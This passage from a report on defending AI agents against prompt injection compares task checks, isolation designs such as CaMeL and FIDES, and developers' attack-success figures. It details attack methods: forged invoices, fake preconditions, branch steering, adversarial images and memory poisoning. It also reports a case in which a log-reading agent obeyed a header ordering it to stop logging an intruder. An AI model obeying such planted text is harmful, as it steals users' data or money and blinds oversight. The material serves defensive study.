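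The study also gives limited support to the idea that checking actions against the request is what stops attacks. The team removed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen3-4B and tested each version with a single static attack, which imitates the markers for trusted messages. Most of the resistance came from adversarial training on the collected attacks, which cut the attack's success rate from 46.19% to 3.57% without the agent writing out any checks. Adding the checks lowered it only to 2.38%, and adding the token reward brought it to 1.43%. The checks helped more with the user's work, raising the share of tasks the agent finished under attack from 45.48% to 56.90%.

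### Requests that leave the action open

A task check can only catch an attack if the user's request rules something out. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to complete a to-do list. The check then has to accept every task on the list, including any that an attacker has added.

Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave open, and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user had not named any action. They add that people typically use agents for the less precise kinds of request, because they want to delegate the details. The two invoice cases show what this does to a task check:

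| Request | Left open | Case A (order to forward the inbox) | Case B (false account number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay 500 euros to this account" | Nothing | Stands out | Stands out |
| "Pay the attached invoice" | Amount and account | Stands out | Passes |
| "Deal with my inbox" | The actions too | May pass, since forwarding mail is normal inbox work | Passes |

A stricter check does not solve this, because honest documents also contain instructions that the agent should follow. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on 60 open-ended tasks, such as shopping and work on GitHub, and every task includes helpful instructions from third parties. None of the nine well-known defences it tested did well enough for real use. A few let too many attacks through, and most of the rest blocked too much legitimate work. Some of the nine had stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo with almost no loss of performance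 on legitimate work. He and colleagues used AgentDyn's tasks for training, so they measured performance on ordinary work with other tasks. Their good results are therefore better evidence about specific requests than about open-ended ones.

The agent can also ask the user to be more precise. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), a classifier returns vague requests to the user before the agent acts. This is a good time to ask because the agent has not yet read any planted text that could shape the question. Asking later has two problems. Seip and colleagues warn that people who get repeated requests for confirmation start to approve them without looking. Ma and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sehwag and colleagues in which agents became much easier to hijack after being pushed into clarifying an ambiguity. But users who have to spell out every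 step in advance end up doing much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

### Attacks that stay on task

When the request is specific, an attacker can present his goal as a step the task requires. In one of Seip and colleagues' test scenarios, the agent asks a coworker for something over chat, and the reply frames a malicious instruction as a precondition for getting it. Attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues also invented prerequisites. In case A, the thief could claim that the supplier needs the earlier correspondence before it can accept a payment.

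A judge cannot dismiss every such claim, because many are true. Suppliers do ask for order numbers, and websites do require registration before a purchase. Often the agent's only evidence about whether a step is necessary is the attacker's text. The rule in *PIPETTE* that retrieved text cannot authorise a new goal is clear enough when the attacker asks for the whole inbox, but less clear when the attacker asks for a single email that the supplier could plausibly need. A check with a zero threshold, like Jia and colleagues', would let the agent send that email if the judge thought doing so helped the payment at all.

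Case B does not need a false precondition, because the user asked for the payment. *PIPETTE*'s rule explicitly allows retrieved text to supply data for the user's goal, and an account number is such data. Jia and colleagues' judge would catch an agent that emailed Bob when the user had asked it to email Alice, but only because the user had named Alice.

Injections can also change the result of a task without adding a new action. In an example from *SecPO*, the user asks for a patient's diagnosis and planted text supplies a wrong one. A version of MetaSecAlign followed the planted text, while the agent trained with the paper's new method gave the correct diagnosis. This is one of a handful of selected examples, and that agent could ask questions and order tests to find the right answer. An assistant that has only a false invoice has no similar way to check it.

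An agent with a narrow job is still vulnerable to prompt injection, because an attack can misuse the job itself. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a contest that Lambda, a cloud-computing company, ran with a research centre at Berkeley. Attackers got a false executive approval past an agent that handled expenses, and made a supply agent reorder 50 times the proper quantity. Lambda considers these the same move in different vocabulary. It counted only attacks that won, so the figure does not show how often such attacks fail.

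### Which agents the premise fits

A narrow task makes attacks easiest to recognise when the user names both the action and its important details, and the agent's job does not involve following other people's instructions. Examples include adding a meeting with a named colleague to a calendar, looking up train times, and summarising a web page, since a summary needs no outgoing message or payment. Checking actions against the task can stop nearly any theft through such an agent, although a planted sentence could still distort a summary.

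Inbox managers and coding agents that handle problems reported by strangers are hard to limit to a narrow task, because outsiders determine much of what these agents have to do. Developers can still rule out a few actions, such as publishing private files, but they cannot derive a short list of expected actions from the user's request.

Agents that pay invoices, approve expenses or issue refunds fall in between. A check can confine them to their one job, which stops case A. The thief in case B wants the agent to do that job, so the check has to cover the account number as well as the action. A company could have staff enter each supplier's account when they take on the supplier, and allow payments only to those accounts. The thief would then have to deceive whoever changes the supplier's records.

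## Isolating the agent from untrusted text

A rule that money can go only to accounts staff have entered holds even when a forged invoice fools the assistant, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. Many security engineers generalise from such rules to a third position in the dispute, that language models may never be robust in the worst case but the systems around them can still be safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes its title from this view. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, shares it because he distrusts detectors. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he wrote that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

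Isolation does little for image classifiers, because a classifier's only product is its answer, whereas an agent usually does harm through tool calls that software can check. Engineers can put limits around a classifier, for instance by requiring a door code as well as a face match, but that means relying on the classifier less. Isolation is also less useful for an agent whose product is an answer, such as a summary of a web page, because it doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

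### One model plans, another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, an ordinary program, passes messages between the two. It replaces any text the quarantined model has written freely with placeholder names, so the privileged model never sees that text.

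Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the attached invoice.

1. The privileged model tells the controller to open the attachment. The controller stores the text as VAR1.
2. The privileged model has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount from VAR1. The controller stores the answers as VAR2 and VAR3.
3. The privileged model orders a payment of VAR3 to VAR2, and the controller fills in the real values.

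In case A, where the invoice contains an order to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may well obey. But it has no tool for sending mail, and the privileged model never receives the order. If π(*u*) is the plan that the privileged model makes from the request *u*, and "tools" picks out which tools a set of actions uses, then

$$\text{tools}\big(A(u,d)\big) \subseteq \text{tools}\big(\pi(u)\big) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

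This holds for every text *d*, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, because *d* is not an input to π.

The guarantee assumes that the user has not pasted an attacker's text into the request and that the controller never passes untrusted text to the privileged model. Willison worried that both assumptions could fail, because people can be tricked into copying and pasting text, and developers who keep adding features will eventually let untrusted text through. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and tiresome to use.

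It also has a gap that he missed, which Debenedetti and a team at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but anyone who can edit them can change the address. The agent then sends the right document with the right tool, but to the wrong person. Case B, the false account number, exploits the same gap, because the plan is what the user wanted but the thief supplied one of its values.

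### CaMeL and the payment rule

The DeepMind team's system, CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), closes this gap by recording where each value came from. Its planner writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. For the invoice, the program might look like this, with `ask_reader` standing for a question to the quarantined model:

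```python
invoice = read_attachment()
account = ask_reader("Which account should get the money?", invoice)
amount  = ask_reader("How much is due?", invoice)
send_payment(account, amount)
```

1. The planner writes the program from the request alone, before anyone opens the invoice. Case A fails here, because no line of the program sends mail and the invoice cannot add one.
2. The interpreter opens the invoice and tags its text. The tag is called a capability, and in the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026) it records the sources of a value and who may read it.
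3. The quarantined model returns an account number and an amount. Each must fit a required type, so it cannot return a paragraph of instructions as an account number. The interpreter gives both values the invoice's tag, since they derive from the invoice.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter passes the tool call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a piece of code that allows or denies the call. A sensible policy for payments demands an account from a trusted source. This account came from the invoice, so the policy denies the payment or refers it to the user.

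In Case B, the attack reaches the last step, and only a policy on payments stops CaMeL from paying the thief. A policy of asking the user is not much better than no policy, because the user would probably approve the payment.

Limiting payments to known suppliers takes the decision away from both the model and the user. Let *R* be the set of accounts that staff have entered, and let the software refuse every other payee. Then

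$$\text{payee}\big(A(u,d)\big) \in R \quad \text{for every } d.$$

The thief's account is not in *R*, so no invoice can get money to him, however convincing the model finds it. This holds only if untrusted content cannot change *R*, so the assistant must have no tool for editing the supplier records, and staff must not update them based on an email alone.

The thief can still affect the amount, so he might cause the company to overpay a real supplier, which earns him nothing unless he is that supplier. A second rule could check amounts against purchase orders. The defense causes some delay, since the first invoice from any new supplier has to wait for a person.

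### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES, whose planner decides one step at a time. It relies on information-flow control, an old technique in computer security that attaches a label to every piece of data and passes the label on to anything computed from it. One label says whether the data are trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Another lists the people who may read them. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

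$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y,$$

where ⊔ combines two labels in the more restrictive way. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than that of the data the planner has read so far, FIDES hides the new data in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to other tools, have a quarantined model answer questions about it, or open it. If the planner opens it, all of its later decisions become untrusted.

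Two policies then govern tool calls. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and the tool call's arguments rest on trusted data. It may send data out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. The second policy limits the damage even after a successful hijacking. In case A, a stranger is not a permitted reader of the user's inbox, so the software would block sending them its contents even if the planner had read and followed the planted instruction.

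Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, meaning that private data never flow directly into anything an outsider can observe. The property does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent orders a taxi to the hospital only when a medical letter contains bad news, the taxi firm can learn something about the letter. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean banning almost any outward action after the agent has read something private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this compromise because leaks through an agent's decisions can be made efficient, and it presents a system that tracks them as well.

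Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one static attack, which succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on. A static attack would normally prove little, but the policies do not depend on recognising the attack. The labelling and scoring matter more. The team labelled as untrusted every field in which AgentDojo plants an injection, while a real developer has to work out which fields strangers can write in. AgentDojo's own checks also still counted three successes. The team dismissed these on inspection, as it did similar cases elsewhere, because the software had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text, so the reported zero means only that no attack broke the policy.

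### The rule against combining three powers

Developers who don't want to build an interpreter can follow a rule from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data by injection. The assistant in case A has all three, but if its developer removes its ability to send mail, it cannot carry out the planted order.

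Meta has turned this into its Agents Rule of Two. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. A Chinese-language handbook, *Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则*, adds that an agent needing all three must at least have supervision or reliable validation.

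The rule assumes that the developer knows every way data can leave the system. Thacker's example of a leaking image address showed that an assistant can send data out without any tool for sending. In 2023, Willison advised letting assistants show links and images only from approved sites. The security blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025) raises the harder problem that spam and private messages arrive in the same mailbox. Access to the mailbox gives an agent two of the three properties, so under the rule a mail assistant could never send a reply unsupervised.

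Willison's version covers only stolen data, so it does not address case B, in which the thief takes money and no secrets. Meta's version is broader. A payment system is presumably a sensitive system, so an agent that reads strangers' invoices and pays them would have all three properties and need supervision. The rule does not specify what the supervisor should check, and a supervisor who looks only at the invoice will approve the payment.

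### What isolation costs

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks an agent still completes when nobody attacks it. The table gives their GPT-4o results, along with the number of injections that succeeded in the separate attack test.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Planner that never sees tool results | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
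| Ordinary planner with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The third row gives a rough idea of how much a strict version of the three-powers rule reduces task completion, because that agent loses most of its consequential tools as soon as it reads something untrusted. FIDES with policies does better in three of the four settings, but averaged over all four it finishes only about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% without a defence.

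Part of this loss occurs because the model handles variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. The rest of the loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the payment because the instruction to pay came from the file. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the agent can't choose the right sequence of actions without reading the data.

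Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo at up to 30%. They consider the comparison with an unprotected agent unfair, because developers seldom let such an agent act alone on anything that matters. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, asks for approval before any tool call that does more than read. An agent with labels has to ask only when a call would break a policy, so the fairer comparison is how many tasks each agent finishes without asking a person for approval.

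Isolation lets an agent finish more tasks without interrupting the user. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without interruption. Labels raised the figure to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1%, and a new agent, Prudentia, to 59.1%. Prudentia takes the policies into account when planning, for instance by not opening a variable it doesn't need. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

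This convenience is risky because a user who doesn't read the list carefully would also approve a planted eleventh job. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject every malicious request, and they leave the design of approval screens that help people do so to later work. Their measure is also useful only to developers who would otherwise have asked for approval. Developers who would have let the agent act without approval still face the loss shown in the table.

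### Agents that operate a computer by screenshot

Isolation is hardest for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Software can check the arguments of a payment call, but a click specifies only a position. Its effect depends on what is at that position, and the screen mixes the site's own buttons with text and images from strangers.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL to such agents. Their planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program in advance for everything that might appear. The program branches on a quarantined vision model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The team reports keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counts as done if any of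 five attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%.

An attacker cannot add an action to such a program but can influence which branch runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The program tells the agent to close any cookie banner, so the agent clicks the fake one, which opens the attacker's site. In another, the attacker alters the pixels of an advertisement by gradient search until the vision model returns the position the attacker wants. This attack got past a check by a second model, even when the team made the check strict enough to raise many false alarms. Isolating the planner therefore still leaves a model that reads images and is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Foerster and colleagues had left out policies on the content of actions, because a click contains little that a policy could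 check.

A different approach hides the untrusted parts of the screen from the planner. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), website owners mark every element that strangers can write in, and software replaces each one with a placeholder. This requires the owners' cooperation. When Seip and colleagues had language models do the marking instead, 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text stayed visible, depending on the model.

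Seip and colleagues therefore start with a blank screen and uncover only what fixed rules identify as the site's own. The rules count a region as untrusted if anyone but the site's operator can change what it displays. On 160 screens they labelled by hand, the rules left no untrusted free text visible, but they also hid 62% to 77% of the safe items.

The planner often needs a value from the hidden part, such as a recipient's address. Seip and colleagues release it only after a check that the value cannot influence. A component that has never seen the value uses trusted sources to work out what it should be, and ordinary code compares the two. For example, a recipient has to match the user's contact book, just as a payee has to match the supplier records in the rule for case B.

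They tested this with attacks that swap one value for another of the same type, such as an email from an address that closely resembles a colleague's. The table gives results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Agent | Orders posing as a required step: attacks / tasks done | Swapped values: attacks / tasks done | Ordinary desktop tasks done | Ordinary web tasks done |
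|---|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | 46.2% / 95.4% | 43.6% / 53.4% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
| CaMeL for computer use | 0% / 18.5% | 0% / 18.8% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Seip and colleagues' design | 0% / 86.2% | 0% / 50.9% | 30.6% | 50.5% |

Under attack, the new design completes nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent. On ordinary tasks, it completes a little over half as many and uses about four to seven times as many tokens. Seip and colleagues produced the figures for CaMeL by running it themselves, and it competes with their own design, so the figures may understate its performance. The new design protects only the integrity of the agent's actions, so it does not stop the agent from posting something private on a public forum.

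For comparison, the team ran ten hard attacks on Anthropic's computer-use service, which has safety classifiers but no isolation of this kind. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an impostor with a lookalike address, a mistake that a contact book would have caught.

### How much influence the data must have

A totally isolated agent would be useless. An assistant that pays invoices, for example, must take the amount from the invoice. Designers therefore let some information through, but they disagree about how much is safe. Costa and colleagues would let a planner act on a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. Seip and colleagues reply that one bit can be enough to push the planner into a branch that suits the attacker.

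Both are right about different attacks. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain a new instruction, but it can select among the instructions the planner has already written. With *k* such questions, an attacker who controls every answer can choose among up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> routes through the plan, or 1,024 routes for ten questions. The harm the attacker can do depends on the steps in those routes. For example, suppose the plan updates the supplier records whenever a supplier announces new bank details. One false yes and one false account number then put the thief into *R*, and the payment rule allows payments to him from then on.

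Some tasks can't be done without relying on untrusted text. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding and buying a laptop that meets some condition, when the only information about that condition is in the seller's description. A safe agent then has to give up or ask for help. They also had to treat GitHub as a reliable reference, although strangers can publish there, because some of their tasks would otherwise have been impossible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the usual remedies as controlled exceptions. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose, and declassification releases selected private data. Attackers can try to exploit each exception.

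False content can also pass through channels that the policy allows. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a colleague. Costa and colleagues note that one of the emails could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. The policy would still allow the message because the tool and recipient are correct. It could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the agent could not send email summaries at all.

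Someone also has to write the policies, which Debenedetti's team names as a main weakness of CaMeL, together with the burden on users. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and admits that he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, so he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about such rules. If a policy is too strict, users get a stream of approval requests and approve them out of fatigue. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

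A sound design can also fail in its implementation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python, even in restricted form, has features that make it hard to verify where data can flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk* (2026) describes a failure in multi-agent systems called boundary laundering. In one case, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The planner's program fetched the full text of each site and pasted it into the written task for a second agent, which was to send the messages. Text from a stranger's website thus became part of an instruction that the second agent had every reason to trust.

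### Whether isolation only moves the problem

A pessimist can argue that these defences support the forecast, because nobody would build an interpreter, a labelling system and a register of suppliers around a model that could tell an order from a document. Researchers who favour isolation often agree. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several such designs to ten kinds of agent, from simple assistants to software engineers. It starts from the premise that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences rely on today's language models, according to a passage in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The designs therefore limit what an agent can be asked to do.

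The concession is real, but it covers only the model. The forecast that prompt injection will be as hard to defend against as adversarial images also covers the whole agent, and the payment rule is a counterexample to that part. The rule holds for every invoice, while image defences have achieved a comparable guarantee only against very small changes to a picture.

It is also true that isolation moves the problem, but where it moves matters. In the invoice case, it moves to the supplier records, and an attacker cannot run a gradient search against a list of accounts. He can still phone the accounts department and pretend to be the supplier, but that fraud does not depend on the assistant, and companies can require staff to call back on a known number.

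Isolation helps less when an agent works from screenshots, because the defense then relies partly on a vision model that an attacker can still fool with altered pixels. Isolation limits the harm to branches that the planner has written, so it protects better in tasks with few dangerous branches, such as reading the news, than in tasks with several, such as online banking.

For an open-ended request such as "deal with my inbox", a policy must either block much of the work or allow actions that strangers have chosen. The user can approve each action, but that defeats the purpose of having an assistant. Alternatively, the developer can rely on the model to tell reasonable requests from malicious ones.

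## What developers' tests and real attacks show about remaining risk

When a request is too open-ended for software to check, the user's safety depends on how often an attacker can fool the model. Developers of leading models now publish estimates of this rate. The estimates have fallen quickly, which would be surprising under the pessimistic forecast. How much a low rate means depends on who attacked, how many tries they had and which safeguards were running.

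### What developers report

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer safety document for the same release, support this claim. OpenAI ran the first test itself, using automated attackers from its GPT-Red programme. The share of planted instructions that the model resisted rose from 96.23%, presumably for Sol, to 99.79%, so the attackers' success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. However, OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red attackers, so the test used a kind of attacker that was familiar to Astra.

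Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in hijacking agents, ran the second test. It used 1,810 attacks from contest rounds held between January and April 2026 on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The attackers' goals included stealing data, destroying it and making payments. With 15 tries at each scenario, at least one attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

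When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it published results from a Gray Swan benchmark. The figures appear in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.0% against Opus 5, and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Two months later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. It also warned that Opus 5.5 is in some circumstances more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

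Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different companies' tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's results and 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's. The two tests probably used different selections of attacks, and OpenAI's seem to have been harder to defend against.

The setting matters even more than the selection. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Later models did better in browsers, though perhaps only with safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent,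 running on Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Google and Meta publish different kinds of evidence. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which one injection has to extract private information from many conversations that the attacker has never seen. Google uses optimised attacks because weak ones "do little to inform us". For current Gemini models, Kurakin and colleagues at Google published a study that allowed up to 320 tries and tested the models without their protective software. Meta tests its guardrails separately from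 its models. Two of the guardrails together cut attack success on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, from 17.6% to 1.75%, but this result does not measure any product that people use.

### From one try to many

Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the attacker fails *k* times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

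If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100. At 0.2%, the single-try rate Anthropic reported for Opus 5, it is about 18% after 100 tries and 86% after 1,000. Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate against its browser extension "still represents meaningful risk".

Real attempts are not independent, however. The table compares the formula with testers' measurements. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and are for attacks that Gray Swan classed as very strong.

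| Agent | One try | Tries allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

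The attackers did worse than the formula predicts in every row, and much worse when they had many tries. One reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario *i* has its own success rate $p_i$ and the average over *n* scenarios is $\bar p$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

Suppose every attempt works in 5 of 100 scenarios and none works in the other 95. The success rate is then 5% whether the attacker tries once or a hundred times. If every scenario had the same 5% chance per try, a hundred tries would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates lie between these extremes, which suggests that some tasks are easier to attack than others. That doesn't reassure a user who doesn't know whether his task is one of the easy ones, and an attacker who finds out which tasks are easy will concentrate on them.

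Tries also overlap when an attack program repeats itself, as the two older programs in the study by He and colleagues did. A thousand tries from such a program may include only a few dozen different ones, so a low success rate after a thousand tries is weaker evidence than it looks.

An attacker who learns from earlier tries can succeed more often than the formula for independent tries predicts. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of cases within 150 tries. At that rate, independent tries would have succeeded in about 26% of cases within 320, but the actual figure was 34%. The attacking agents shared notes on what had nearly worked, so their later tries were probably better than their earlier ones.

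Defenders can change the sum as well. A limit of ten tries holds an attacker with a 1% chance per try to about 10%. Detection can do more. Suppose that each failed try has a chance *c* of getting the attacker blocked for good. However long he keeps going, his chance of ever succeeding is then

$$\frac{p}{p+c\,(1-p)}.$$

With *p* at 1% and *c* at only 10%, this comes to about 9%, whereas without detection it would approach certainty.

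Both measures require the defender to recognise a returning attacker. An AI company can close an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, but a company that receives a false invoice from a new address cannot tell that it comes from the thief who sent the last one. If a thief practises on his own copy of the assistant, the victim can't see his failed attempts.

An attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't need many tries at one user, because thousands of agents may visit the page. If 0.2% of visits led to a hijacking, ten thousand visits would produce 20 hijacked agents on average. But agents that run the same model tend to react alike to the same page, so the same average could result if most pages led to no hijackings and a few led to thousands.

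### Whether falling rates count against the forecast

The forecast concerns attackers who adapt, and image defences also did well against fixed attacks before attackers adapted. *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a similar early episode for prompt injection. In 2022, Sandoval and his colleagues found that injections succeeded about 31% of the time on undefended GPT-3 models. They marked off the user's content and trained the models to ignore any instructions inside it, which cut the success rate of attacks that replaced the model's task to roughly zero on the three smaller models. Sandoval now considers such training only one useful layer of defence, because attackers who adapt tend to get past any single layer.

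Sandoval also found that the largest GPT-3 model was easier to fool than the small ones, since it was better at following instructions, including planted ones. He still thinks capability and vulnerability rise together, but this year's results don't fit that view well. Argon resisted injection far better than the smaller Gemini models, and the most capable recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic are also among their most robust. Developers have presumably put much more effort into training these models against injection than Sandoval's team could in 2022.

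Gray Swan's result for Astra comes from attacks that contest players wrote by April, months before the model's release, so the attacks could not be tailored to Astra's defences. All static tests have this weakness. They also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models resisted nearly every attack in them.

A model's behaviour in situations its training did not anticipate is better evidence of the remaining risk. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where messages urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, although it apparently resisted over 96% of attempts in OpenAI's main injection test. Astra followed them 0% of the time. OpenAI had revised the message board test repeatedly to provoke bad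 behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of ordinary risk. But the gap between Sol's two results shows that a model's rate on one test may reveal little about how it handles another kind of attack. Astra's result is encouraging, though OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests were even more informative, because half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra still refused at high rates. A similar result for prompt injections, with attackers who could also adapt, would be strong evidence against the forecast.

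The falling rates are good evidence that criminals who have a few tries and use attack texts copied from others face a harder target than they did a year ago, which is consistent with the forecast. The study by Kurakin and colleagues is still the main evidence about strong attackers with many tries, and its results are mixed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web, describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. The first attack was on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. The security firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether a person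 had made the click, and another extension could fake one with six lines of code. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, Claude read the data silently.

The model made no mistake in following what looked like a proper command from its own software, and a model that resisted injection perfectly would have done the same. The missing protection was a check in ordinary code. Strictly speaking, this was not a prompt injection, since nobody had to plant any text.

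Another of the July attacks poisoned an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. Such an attack usually requires the model to mistake a stranger's text for something worth remembering, and the software to let untrusted text into a store that the agent relies on in later sessions. The repeated-tries formula also understates the harm, because one success can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

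Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, described a case to the French technology site Clubic in which attackers had used injection to hide a break-in. A company had AI agents reading its security logs for signs of attack. Every request to a website carries headers, some of which accept free text, and the attackers wrote into one of them an order to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent obeyed. A final hidden message told it to resume, so nothing looked wrong afterwards. The model mistook data for an order, but the damage also required a design in which the program that read strangers' text could switch off the record of what those strangers did. Software could have prevented this completely by giving the agent read-only access to the logs. (Merveille did not name the company, so nobody can check the account.)

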